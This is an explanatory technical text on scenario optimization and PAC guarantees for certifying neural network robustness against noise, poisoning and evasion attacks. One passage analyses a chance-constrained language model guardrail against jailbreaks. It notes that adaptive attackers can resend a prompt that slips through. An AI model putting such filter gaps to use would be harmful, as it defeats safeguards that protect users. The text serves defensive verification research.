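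Accepting rare failures can also make robust models easier to train. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), worst-case robustness lowers accuracy on clean data and can require an arbitrarily large number of training examples. For some classes of problems, tolerating even an arbitrarily small share of failures reduces the number of examples to what ordinary learning needs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

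This reply works if P matches the noise that the system will meet. Showing that it does takes evidence, because real noise often depends on the input. Wang and colleagues give as examples image noise that increases in dark regions and motion blur that varies with an object's speed. But the objection about attackers remains valid. Anderson and Sojoudi write that high-probability certificates "may completely fail in the presence of adversaries", and they do not intend their method for that setting.

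### Building P from attacks

An analyst worried about attackers can sample attacks instead of noise. The end points of separate PGD attacks are independent if each attack starts from its own random draw. Taheri and colleagues use attacks to generate their scenarios. For poisoning, they use PGD, backdoor attacks (which teach the model to react to a hidden trigger) and Bullseye Polytope, which shifts poisoned images so that the model confuses a chosen target with them. For evasion, they use PGD and AutoAttack.

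This makes the guarantee much more relevant. For the ResNet18 at 16/255, a distribution built from ten-step PGD would give a violation probability of about 99.95%, compared with under 3% for uniform noise. The analyst can also mix attacks. If each of five attacks supplies a fifth of the scenarios, an overall violation probability of at most 1% implies at most 5% for each attack.

The guarantee still covers only attacks that the sampler generates, with the probabilities it gives them. It does not cover an attacker who uses a new method or runs a known one for longer than the analyst did. Taheri and colleagues describe their certificate as requiring no prior knowledge of the attack and covering worst-case poisoning within the radius. The barrier conditions would guarantee this if they held for every poisoning, but the proof gives a PAC guarantee only for all but an ε-fraction of scenarios drawn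 from P.

In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri and Zamani model training as a stochastic system and call the resulting certificate probabilistic. This puts some of the probability in a better place, because training code shuffles its data and draws its starting parameters at random, so the probability describes how often training produces a given result. The attacker's choice of poisoning has no such frequency, and the follow-up still relies on a scenario program to check the certificate.

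### Guarding against a family of distributions

If no single P is convincing, the analyst can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in some family 𝒫:

P[f(x, d) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − ε, for every P in 𝒫.

Geng and Xie call this an ambiguous chance constraint, and the wider field is distributionally robust optimization. Such problems are generally harder to solve than an ordinary CCP, and how much protection they give depends on the chosen family of distributions.

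*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) considers all distributions with a given mean and covariance. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst ε share of outcomes. Requiring this average to be at most zero is stricter than the chance constraint, because the average also depends on how bad the failures are. The condition becomes a semidefinite program, but it requires the network's weights and a matrix with about as many rows as the network has inputs and hidden units, which limits the size of the networks it can verify.

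For the linear classifier, the image fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ under Gaussian noise. Under the worst distribution in the family with the same mean and covariance, the probability rises to about 0.5%, by Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's. The first figure is so small because it relies on the Gaussian assumption. But the family still excludes an attacker who always applies the same perturbation, because the distribution of that perturbation has zero covariance.

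Another common family is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of a chosen centre. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, and *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes ρ as a transportation budget. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) extends a scenario-based guarantee to all distributions in such a ball around the sampling distribution.

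In the slab example, the classifier fails when one pixel is in the top 1% of its range, so uniform sampling gives a violation probability of 1%. A budget of 1% of the pixel's range can push the draws nearest the slab into it, raising the worst violation probability to about 15%. With a budget of about half the range, every draw can move into the slab, and the worst violation probability is 100%. A large enough ball therefore includes the attacker, but a chance constraint over it is no weaker than the robust constraint.

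Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The lowest probability of a correct prediction over a family of distributions lies between the worst-case result and the result for any single distribution in the family. If the family includes point masses, which put all probability on one perturbation, this lowest probability equals the worst-case result. Restricting the family makes the constraint easier to satisfy than the RCP because it excludes attackers who can choose an exact perturbation.

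A search for the worst distribution in a family can miss it. Wang and colleagues search among mixtures of Gaussians. In theory, a distribution that adapts to each image should fool the network at least as often as one that doesn't. In their experiment at 16/255, however, the network stayed correct in 84.17% of cases under the adaptive distribution and 73.25% under the non-adaptive one. The search evidently missed the worst adaptive distribution, so its results are upper estimates of the network's minimum accuracy over the family and shouldn't be used as guaranteed lower bounds.

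### A distribution that reacts to the decision

All these versions fix P, or a family of distributions, before the optimizer chooses x, but attackers change their behaviour once they see the defence. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, therefore let the distribution P_x depend on the decision x. They define a solution as a decision x* with the lowest objective value among all decisions that satisfy the chance constraint under P_x*, the distribution that x* produces.

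To find it, they deploy a decision, draw samples from the response, solve a scenario program on those samples, deploy the result and repeat. They prove that this process converges to a unique solution if each update is a contraction, which means it always brings two different starting decisions closer together. For this to hold, the decision must, among other things, affect the distribution only weakly. Attackers who adapt strongly to each new defence are the main reason for the model, but they are also the most likely to violate this condition.

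Their test case is a language model guardrail, a filter meant to block jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the model's safety training). The guardrail is a linear classifier that works on embeddings, which are numerical representations of the prompts. After each update, simulated attackers adapt their prompts to the new filter. Zhu and Han show in plots that the filter's weights settle as the number of samples grows, but they don't report how often attacks succeed before or after the updates.

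The attacker model also appears to have a sign error. Malicious prompts have the label y = −1, and the filter, with weights w, classifies an embedding ξ correctly by a safe margin if y⟨w, ξ⟩ is at least 1. As printed, the attacker maximizes y⟨w, ξ⟩ minus a penalty for changing the prompt, and the formula for the altered prompts has the same sign, so the attack makes malicious prompts easier to detect. An attacker who wants to evade the filter would reduce y⟨w, ξ⟩, which would make the chance constraint harder to satisfy.

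Letting the distribution depend on the current defence answers part of the objection, because the samples then come from attackers who have seen that defence. The result is still a chance constraint under the distribution of their responses. With ε = 1%, up to one in a hundred prompts may be misclassified, and an attacker who finds a malicious prompt that gets through can send it again.

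## The scenario program: imposing the constraint on random samples only

The scenario convex program (SCP) has the same objective and decision variables as the RCP, but imposes the constraint only on N perturbations d₁, …, d_N, each drawn independently from P:

minimize cᵀx over x in X, subject to f(x, dᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is an ordinary convex program with N constraints, which standard software can solve.

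### Solving the margin program by hand

When the model is fixed and the margin η is the only variable, the program is to minimize η subject to g(x₀ + dᵢ) ≤ η for every i. The smallest η that satisfies all N constraints is the largest of the N sampled values:

η_N = max over i of g(x₀ + dᵢ).

No solver is necessary. The analyst runs the network N times and keeps the highest value of g.

The failing one-dimensional classifier from earlier has g(d) = −0.5 + 3·max(0, d − 0.8) and a worst case of +0.1. If five uniform draws between −1 and 1 give d = −0.71, −0.12, 0.35, 0.64 and 0.87, then g is −0.5 for the first four and −0.29 for the last, so η₅ = −0.29 and the classifier looks robust. A sixth draw at 0.99 would raise the optimum to +0.07 and expose the failure. Even with 100 draws, there is a 19% chance that all of them miss the failing region.

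Likewise, the optimum for the poisoning certificate of Taheri and colleagues is the largest value that any of the three barrier conditions takes on a scenario where that condition applies.

### An optimistic and random answer

Any x that the RCP allows also satisfies the N sampled constraints. The SCP therefore minimizes the same objective over a larger set, and its optimum can't exceed the RCP's. For a safety margin, η_N is optimistic, since the true worst case may be higher but never lower. Calafiore and Campi contrast this with the usual deterministic approximations of robust programs, which generally shrink the allowed set and are therefore cautious. Bounding the distance between η_N and the true worst case requires further assumptions, which Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues supply.

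The SCP's optimum can be above or below the CCP's. In the example, the CCP's optimum for ε = 5% is −0.2, which is above the SCP's −0.29 from five draws and below its +0.07 from six. But if the SCP's solution satisfies the chance constraint, it is feasible for the CCP, so its objective value can't be lower than the CCP's optimum. The SCP's optimum then lies between those of the CCP and the RCP.

The solution is also random, because different draws would give a different η_N. After the five draws above, a new draw breaks the constraint whenever d is above 0.87, which has a probability of 6.5%. The sixth draw lowers this probability to 0.5%. Since an unlucky sample can always give a bad solution, the guarantee needs a confidence level 1 − β as well as a violation limit ε.

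An analyst who keeps redrawing the samples until the margin turns negative loses that confidence. In *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*, Garatti and Campi give the correction for the related case where the analyst tries M settings and picks one. If each setting's bound is wrong with probability at most β, all M bounds hold simultaneously with confidence at least 1 − Mβ.

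### Support constraints

Most of the N constraints have no effect on the solution. In the example, deleting any of the four draws with g = −0.5 leaves η₅ at −0.29. Only the draw at 0.87 is a support constraint, meaning a sampled constraint whose removal changes the optimum.

A feasible convex program with n decision variables has at most n support constraints. One proof uses Helly's theorem: if finitely many convex sets in n dimensions have no point in common, then some n + 1 or fewer of them have no point in common.

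1. Let J be the optimum, and let Cᵢ be the part of X that satisfies the i-th sampled constraint. Let H be the set of points that cost less than J. All these sets are convex.
2. No point lies in H and in every Cᵢ, because it would beat the optimum.
3. By Helly's theorem, at most n + 1 of these sets already have no common point. H must be among them, because the sets Cᵢ alone share the optimal solution.
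4. So at most n of the sampled constraints are enough to rule out any cost below J. Removing any other constraint leaves the optimum at J, so only these can be support constraints.

In two dimensions, for example, the optimum of a linear program is usually at a corner where two constraint lines meet, and moving or deleting a line elsewhere does not change the optimum.

This limit determines how well the solution generalizes. Imagine drawing N + 1 scenarios, setting one aside at random and solving the program with the other N. The solution violates the scenario set aside only if adding it back would change the solution, which means that it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1. At most n of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and each is equally likely to be the one set aside. The probability of a violation, averaged over all possible samples, is therefore at most

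n/(N + 1).

Calafiore and Campi proved this bound in 2005. For the margin program, n is 1, so 999 draws give an average violation probability of at most 0.1%. The bound does not depend on the size of the network, although evaluating each draw takes more computation for a larger network. The PAC guarantee strengthens this bound on the average over samples to one that holds for the drawn sample with confidence 1 − β.

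Earlier sampling results relied on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how rich the family of possible constraints is. As Calafiore and Campi point out, the VC dimension is hard to bound for most problems and can be infinite for convex ones. An advantage of the VC approach is that its guarantee holds for every choice of x that satisfies the samples. The support argument covers only the optimal choice, so in general it does not apply to a solution the analyst has adjusted by hand. The margin program is an exception, because raising η above η_N cannot increase the violation probability.

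### Fixed and learned certificates

The count n = 1 holds only if we fix the certificate before drawing the scenarios. If the optimizer also chooses the certificate's coefficients using the same scenarios, each coefficient counts as another decision variable.

The linear approximation of Li and colleagues, fitted to a classifier's margin around a CIFAR-10 image, has 3,072 slopes, an intercept and the error bound η, so n = 3,074. With 10,000 scenarios, the average violation probability is at most 31%. If the analyst takes the slopes and intercept from elsewhere and uses the 10,000 scenarios only to measure the error, n is 1 and the bound falls to 0.01%. With fewer than 3,074 scenarios, the bound for the joint fit is useless, since the fit may match every sample and still be wrong everywhere else.

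Learning the certificate jointly also requires convexity. A polynomial certificate meets this requirement if the conditions are linear in its coefficients, but a neural network does not. Taheri and colleagues train their network beforehand, so it needs only the one-variable check. That check must use fresh scenarios, because a negative margin on the training scenarios may only reflect successful training.

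### What the theory assumes

The leave-one-out argument uses the i.i.d. assumption to treat every scenario as equally likely to be the one set aside. The other assumptions concern the program itself.

The scenario program must have a solution for every sample. Calafiore gives an example with one variable in which half of all draws require x ≥ 1 and the other half require x to lie between −2 and −1. Two draws are incompatible half the time. When they are compatible, the solution violates the constraint from a new draw with probability 50%. So for any ε below 50%, the chance of getting a solution with a violation probability above ε is one half. A claim in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* implies that this chance is at most (1 − ε)², which is about a quarter for ε close to 50%. Calafiore's corrected bound replaces n with n + 1, because an infeasible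 program can have n + 1 support constraints.

The margin program always has a solution. Taheri and colleagues also require η ≤ 0, which is harmless here because the restricted program either has the same solution η_N as before or has none, in which case the analyst issues no certificate.

The optimal solution must also be unique, or the analyst must fix a tie-break rule in advance, such as choosing the optimal solution with the smallest norm. Otherwise a solver could return different solutions for the same scenarios, and "the violation probability of the solution" would be ambiguous.

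The sharper results also need non-degeneracy, which means that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution. This can fail if the same scenario is drawn twice. Removing one copy leaves the solution unchanged, so neither copy is a support constraint, but removing both may change the solution. Repeats can occur whenever P gives positive probability to a single perturbation. Calafiore shows that non-degeneracy is not needed if the allowed set always has an interior, as the margin program's half-line does.

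### Counting the support after solving

Many programs have far fewer support constraints than variables, and a bound based on n is then too loose. In *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, Campi and Garatti (2018) solve the program first, count the support constraints and base the bound on that number.

In one example, Campi and Garatti drew 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions and found the smallest sphere containing all of them. The program has 101 variables, 100 for the centre and one for the radius. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the older theory guarantees that a new point falls outside the sphere with probability at most 15.17%. Only 28 points touched the sphere, and taking this into account lowers the bound to 6.71%. Because they had generated the points themselves, they could also calculate the true probability, which was 3.67%.

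We can't replace 101 with 28 in the older formula. The result, 5.97%, would be right for a problem known in advance to have 28 support constraints. In the sphere problem, the number varied between 20 and 43 over 500 repetitions, so the bound has to allow for a low count occurring by chance.

### Removing scenarios

A single extreme scenario can dominate the optimum, so the analyst may want to discard a few. In the margin program with 1,000 draws, removing the five highest values makes the sixth highest the new η. If there are no ties, a new draw exceeds it with an average probability of 6/1,001, or about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% if all draws are kept.

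Calafiore proves a bound for general convex programs. It requires that the removal rule not depend on the order of the draws and that the final solution violate every removed scenario. With several decision variables, the bound contains a factor that grows quickly with the number of scenarios removed. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2023), in *On the Exact Feasibility of Convex Scenario Programs With Discarded Constraints*, note that the existing bound is not tight and analyse a scheme that removes scenarios in stages.

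Garatti and Campi instead let the optimizer violate sampled constraints, but add to the objective a penalty proportional to the total violation. Every violated scenario counts towards the number that determines the bound.

Both methods are better suited to random noise than to attacks, because an analyst can discard a sampled adversarial example and the certificate can still be statistically correct, even though the analyst already knows how to fool the classifier.

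### When the program is not convex

Without convexity, a program can have more than n support constraints. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, draw a program in which all six constraints are support constraints. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number of support constraints has no upper limit.

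*Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) shows how this happens with an example. Each scenario places a tent, shaped like an inverted V, on a line, and the task is to find the lowest point that lies on or above all the tents. The solution sits in a valley between tents. Removing a tent elsewhere can open a deeper valley, so constraints that don't touch the solution can still affect it. In 500 repetitions with 400 tents and only two decision variables, the number of scenarios that determined the solution ranged from one to nine.

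The complexity replaces n. It is the size of the smallest set of scenarios that gives the same solution on its own. It is unknown before solving, so the analyst can't choose N in advance to reach a given ε. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi proved a bound that needs neither convexity nor non-degeneracy. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the violation probability is at most 5.4% if the complexity is 6, and at most 7.7% if it is 11. The bound also covers an algorithm that returns a suboptimal solution, provided the solution satisfies all the sampled constraints.

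Garatti and Campi's later bound is tighter, at about 3.1% for a complexity of 6. It requires the decision rule to be consistent, meaning that the order of the scenarios doesn't matter and that adding scenarios changes the decision if and only if the existing decision violates at least one of the new ones. Exact optimization with a fixed tie-break rule meets this requirement, but an algorithm that gets stuck in local optima may not.

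A known limit on the complexity isn't enough to restore the convex bound. Garatti and Campi construct a problem in which the complexity never exceeds 2, but after two draws there is a 50% chance that the solution fails on practically every new scenario. Under the convex formula for n = 2, the chance that the violation probability exceeds 90% would be at most 19%.

Finding the complexity can also take a lot of computation, which *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) describes as typically exponential in N. A greedy search is faster. It removes one scenario at a time, solves the program again and restores the scenario if the solution has changed. The search may not find the smallest set, but a set that is too large only loosens the bound.

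### Constraints with additive uncertainty

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) considers a class of non-convex programs with constraints of the form h(x) ≤ b(d), where the decision x and the uncertain quantity d appear on opposite sides. However complicated h is, N sampled constraints of this form are equivalent to the single constraint h(x) ≤ minᵢ b(dᵢ), so the analyst can skip the search.

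With q constraints of this kind, the analyst takes q such minima. Finding them means solving a convex scenario program with q variables. Gallo and colleagues prove that the violation probability of its solution is an upper bound on that of any x that satisfies the samples, whether or not x is optimal. For q = 1, this program is the margin program with the sign reversed.

The method was tested on scheduling four power generators over 24 hours, using Spanish electricity demand as the scenarios. The program has 480 variables, of which 384 are yes-or-no decisions. The greedy search for the complexity took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average. Counting the scenarios that supply the 24 minima took half a millisecond and gave an equal or slightly looser bound.

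Adding scenarios in batches and stopping once the count was low enough also reduced the number of scenarios. For a violation limit of 10% and β = 10⁻⁶, fixing the sample size in advance would require 533 scenarios, but the batch method needed at most 376 in each of 100 runs.

A certificate learned from the scenarios doesn't have this structure, because its coefficients multiply functions of the scenario and the two sides can't be separated.

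### The Scen-Opt toolbox

In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) released what they describe as the first open-source software for convex scenario programs. It handles linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs. After solving a program, the software picks out the constraints that appear to influence the optimum, checks that those constraints alone give the same optimum, and removes any redundant ones. It then reports the complexity and a bound on the violation probability, with a warning if it detects degeneracy. The table shows five of their twelve benchmarks, all with β = 10⁻⁶.

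| Benchmark | Decision variables | Scenarios | Complexity | Upper bound on violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability certificate | 6 | 500 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Robot navigation | 118 | 500 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Smallest enclosing ellipsoid | 15 | 569 | 5 | 5.2% |
| Iris flower classifier | 3 | 150 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Power dispatch | 120 | 150 | 34 | 45.0% |

The first two benchmarks have the same bound because only one scenario determined the solution in each, even though one benchmark has about twenty times as many variables as the other.

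The stability certificate is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that proves a system stable if it never increases as the system runs. The software learns the function's six coefficients from the same 500 scenarios that certify it. With 500 scenarios, a certificate fixed in advance would have a bound of about 2.7%, so learning the coefficients raised the bound only slightly in this case. The analyst could not have been sure of this beforehand, since the complexity might have been as high as six.

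Scen-Opt does not yet support non-convex programs, so it can't train a neural network certificate. It could check a trained one, but η would be the only variable, so the check only requires finding the largest of N numbers.

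## The PAC guarantee: how many samples, and what they prove

Campi and Garatti proved the standard guarantee for the solution of a scenario program in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. For a convex program with n decision variables and N i.i.d. scenarios, the solution x_N satisfies

Pᴺ[V(x_N) > ε] ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^{N−i}.

Here V(x_N) is the solution's violation probability, Pᴺ is the probability over all N draws, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N scenarios. The sum is the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

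If N is large enough that the sum is at most β, the solution satisfies the chance constraint with confidence at least 1 − β. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call the smallest such number N(ε, β). It depends on the program only through n, so it is the same for every network, perturbation set and sampling distribution.

The bound holds with equality for programs that have exactly n support constraints with probability one, so no tighter bound holds for all convex programs. Campi and Garatti give the example of 1,650 random points in the plane and the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them. The program has three variables: the slope, height and half-width of the strip. The chance that more than 1% of the distribution lies outside the strip is about 10⁻⁵, whatever density the points come from. For the smallest disc around the same points, which also has three variables, 10⁻⁵ is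 only an upper limit, because two points at opposite ends of a diameter sometimes determine the disc alone.

### The proof for one variable

In the margin program, n is 1 and the solution η_N is the largest sampled value of g. If G is the value of g at a random draw from P, then V(η) = P[G > η].

1. V(η) never increases as η rises. Let q be the smallest η with V(η) ≤ ε, which is the optimum of the chance-constrained program. Such a smallest value exists because V is continuous from the right.
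2. V(η_N) is above ε exactly when η_N is below q. Since η_N is the largest of the sampled values, this means that all N of them are below q.
3. One draw gives a value below q with probability at most 1 − ε. For any η below q, V(η) is above ε, so P[G ≤ η] is less than 1 − ε. Letting η rise towards q gives P[G < q] ≤ 1 − ε.
4. The draws are independent, so all N values are below q with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ.

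Hence Pᴺ[V(η_N) > ε] ≤ (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the theorem for n = 1. To make this at most β, take logarithms of (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β and divide by ln(1 − ε). That number is negative, so the inequality reverses:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For β = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.01, ln β is −9.2103 and ln(1 − ε) is −0.01005. Their ratio is 916.4, so the analyst needs 917 scenarios. For the same β and ε = 0.005, the analyst needs 1,838.

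With a fixed number of scenarios N, we can solve for ε instead, which gives ε = 1 − β^{1/N}. Taheri and colleagues do this for their poisoning certificate. For one network trained on MNIST, they use 1,800 scenarios, each of which requires a complete training run. With β = 10⁻⁴, they report a violation probability of 0.005 (0.51% before rounding).

Calafiore and Campi had already bounded the average violation probability by n/(N + 1), but a guarantee derived from that bound requires far more scenarios than this theorem does. When n = 1, the average is at most 1/(N + 1), so by Markov's inequality V exceeds ε with probability at most 1/((N + 1)ε). For ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁴, that argument needs 999,999 scenarios, while the theorem needs 917.

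### More decision variables

The leave-one-out argument for the average extends to a proof for larger n. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a general version. Suppose the program always has exactly n support constraints, and we solve it with N scenarios and then draw M more. If the solution has violation probability V, it satisfies the constraints of all M new scenarios with probability (1 − V)ᴹ.

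They all satisfy it exactly when the n support constraints of the combined program, with N + M scenarios, are among the first N. Since every set of n scenarios is equally likely to be the support, averaging over the samples gives

E[(1 − V)ᴹ] = C(N, n) / C(N + M, n).

This holds for every M, and these averages determine the distribution of V, which is the beta distribution with parameters n and N − n + 1. The probability that V exceeds ε is the binomial sum in the theorem.

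If the number of support constraints varies from sample to sample, the formula for samples with k of them has an extra factor, which is the probability of having k support constraints with N + M scenarios divided by the same probability with N. Calafiore shows that the observed k alone doesn't determine the distribution of V, because two problems with the same k can have different factors. This is why the observed count of 28 could not simply replace 101 in the sphere example.

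Solving the binomial sum for N takes a computer, but a simpler condition is sufficient:

ε ≥ (2/N)(ln(1/β) + n), or equivalently N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n).

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly sharper version, with e/(e − 1), about 1.58, in place of 2. The table compares the numbers of scenarios these formulas give for β = 10⁻⁵. The last column uses the bound that Calafiore and Campi published in 2006, two years before the exact theorem.

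| ε | Exact, n = 1 | Exact, n = 10 | Simple condition, n = 10 | 2006 bound, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 285 | 431 | 579 |
| 5% | 225 | 581 | 861 | 1,344 |
| 1% | 1,146 | 2,942 | 4,303 | 8,675 |
| 0.5% | 2,297 | 5,895 | 8,606 | 18,943 |

Going from one variable to ten multiplies the number of scenarios by about 2.6. For large n, the growth is close to linear, because the coin has to produce at least n heads almost every time, so Nε must be somewhat above n. The linear approximation of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,074 variables would need about 328,000 scenarios for ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁴, or about 617,000 by the simple condition. If the slopes and intercept were fixed beforehand, 917 would be enough.

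### What ε and β refer to

In this guarantee, ε limits a share of perturbations, and β limits a share of the possible samples.

If many analysts each drew 917 perturbations of the same image and computed their own η_N, at most one in 10,000 would get a margin that more than 1% of perturbations exceed. If g takes no value with positive probability, V(η_N) would average 0.11% across the analysts, with half of them below 0.08% and about one in a hundred above 0.5%. No analyst can tell from the sample how large their own V(η_N) is, so each has to report the 1% bound.

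For one variable, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Confidence | ε = 10% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 88 | 917 | 9,206 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 219 | 2,292 | 23,015 |

Increasing confidence takes relatively few extra scenarios because each additional draw multiplies β, the chance of an undetected problem, by 1 − ε. At ε = 1%, dividing β by ten takes about 229 more scenarios, and reducing it from one in ten thousand to one in ten billion makes the sample only two and a half times as large. Reducing ε takes many more scenarios because a region with probability ε comes up only about once in every 1/ε draws. Dividing ε by ten therefore takes about ten times as many scenarios, and no finite number achieves ε = 0.

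A run of 917 draws without a failure is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. The one-dimensional classifier that fails on 1.7% of its interval would pass this test about twice in ten million attempts. A classifier that fails on 0.1% would pass 40% of the time, and one that fails on a millionth would almost always pass.

Neither ε nor β gives the probability that a particular perturbation is harmless. For a fixed classifier and a fixed perturbation, the prediction either changes or it doesn't, so if an attacker has found a perturbation that works, ε = 1% does not mean that it will fail 99% of the time. Similarly, once the analyst has drawn the scenarios, V(η_N) is a fixed but unknown number. If β = 10⁻⁴, the 99.99% confidence describes how often the procedure produces a true bound, not the probability that this classifier is robust. To assign a probability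 to this one classifier, the analyst would also need a prior, which describes how likely different failure rates were thought to be before the test.

A bound that holds for every perturbation requires some knowledge of what happens between the samples. Samari and colleagues' survey of data-driven verification therefore separates PAC and scenario guarantees from those based on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function can change, and those based on known structure in the system.

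### The same bound from counting failures

For one variable, ε equals the Clopper–Pearson limit, a much older exact binomial upper limit on the failure probability. Suppose the analyst only checks whether g is negative, draws N perturbations and sees no failures. If the true failure probability is p, this outcome has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the largest p for which that probability is at least β, which is 1 − β^{1/N}.

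If N draws produce no failures, the failure probability is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 draws, the limit is 1%.

If the certificate is fixed and the question is yes or no, the optimization program adds nothing to a simple pass/fail test. It is useful because it also provides a margin. The binomial test requires a threshold fixed in advance, such as zero, but the scenario theorem also holds for a threshold η_N computed from the data. If η_N is −0.2, the analyst can conclude from the same draws that the correct class leads by at least 0.2 on all but a fraction ε of perturbations.

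Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, apply the zero-failure formula to systems with uncertain transition probabilities. They draw N versions of the system and check a property in each. If some versions fail, they divide β by N and solve a binomial equation for the observed number of failures. For a single property fixed in advance, the division keeps the limit valid but is unnecessary, because the Clopper–Pearson limit already holds for any number of failures. With 917 draws, one failure and β = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 1.27% without the division and about 2.1% with it.

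Estimating a whole distribution takes far more samples than bounding one end of it. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues compared the two in a toolbox that checks whether a network's outputs stay inside a given set when its inputs are random. To estimate the whole distribution, they used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the largest error in the estimated share of values below any threshold. It requires ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples, so halving the error ε quadruples the number.

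The test network had four inputs and two outputs. The inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean. The task was to shrink a circle of radius 20,000 as far as possible while still containing 99.9% of the outputs, with 99.9% confidence. The DKW method used 3,800,452 samples and the scenario method used 12,510. The exact formula for one variable would have required 6,905.

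The scenario method used a smaller sample but produced a much larger circle, with a radius of about 16,200 compared with 770. Its radius is the largest of the 12,510 sampled values, which, with such extreme inputs, is usually far above the value that 99.9% of outputs stay below. The DKW method estimates that value directly, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. The estimated share of outputs inside the circle can be off by 0.1 percentage points, so the inequality guarantees only 99.8%.

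Adding scenarios to the margin program lowers ε but never lowers η_N, because the maximum of a larger sample is at least as high. An analyst who draws far more scenarios than the target ε requires therefore gets a more cautious margin, unless they discard some of the highest values.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a widely used method for turning a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. In its common form, split conformal prediction, the analyst sets aside N examples and scores how badly the model's answer fits each one. The analyst then uses a threshold taken from these scores to choose which answers go into the set for a new example.

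*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that finding the threshold is a one-variable scenario program. The program discards the r highest scores, then finds the smallest threshold that is at least as high as every remaining score. With r = 0, the threshold is the highest score, just as η_N is the highest value of g.

The usual conformal guarantee concerns the average. If there are no ties, the leave-one-out argument shows that the new score exceeds all N earlier scores with probability exactly

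1/(N + 1).

With r discarded scores, the probability is (r + 1)/(N + 1). This single probability covers the N earlier draws and the new one together, whereas the PAC guarantee treats them separately.

An average violation probability of 1% requires only 99 draws, but the threshold they produce has a 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, chance of a violation probability above 1%. The average is still 1% because many other thresholds do better. Someone who recalibrates constantly and cares about the long-run error rate may accept this. A developer who certifies one model and deploys it everywhere has only one threshold, and will usually want the 917 draws that make a violation probability above 1% very unlikely.

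Calibration-conditional conformal prediction also has two levels of probability. O'Sullivan and colleagues derive it from scenario theory, with the violation probability following a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and N − r. For r = 0, this distribution gives the formula (1 − ε)ᴺ. They also show that if the number of discards r is fixed in advance, N ≥ (2/ε)(r + ln(1/β)) samples are enough. In the circle example, discarding the ten highest values while keeping ε and β at 0.1% would take at most 33,816 samples, still less than 1% of what the DKW method used.

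According to Calafiore, the two methods agree because a new observation violates the constraint exactly when it would join the observations that determine the answer. The leave-one-out argument relies on this same fact, which doesn't depend on convexity.

In the scenario view, the guarantee also weakens when the data are used to choose more than a threshold. Most conformal methods use one data set to design the prediction sets and another to calibrate their size. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) instead fits several scaling factors, which control the size and shape of the sets, in one linear program on a single data set. Each scaling factor counts towards n, so with 999 examples, none discarded, the bound on the average violation is 0.1% for one factor and 2% for twenty.

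### Testing several radii

The theorem covers one test, but an analyst looking for the largest certified radius usually runs several. Suppose the analyst tests up to k candidate radii, from largest to smallest, and stops at the first one that passes. A radius is bad if more than a fraction ε of the perturbations drawn for it would fail. Each bad radius has at most a β chance of passing by luck, so the chance of certifying a bad radius is at most kβ, as with Garatti and Campi's M settings.

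To keep the overall chance at β, the analyst has to run each test with β/k:

N ≥ ln(β/k) / ln(1 − ε).

For ten radii, ε = 0.5% and an overall β of 10⁻⁴, each test needs 2,297 scenarios instead of 1,838. The increase is modest because the required number of scenarios grows only with the logarithm of the number of radii. The correction is the same whether the analyst reuses one set of scenarios for every radius or draws a new set for each.

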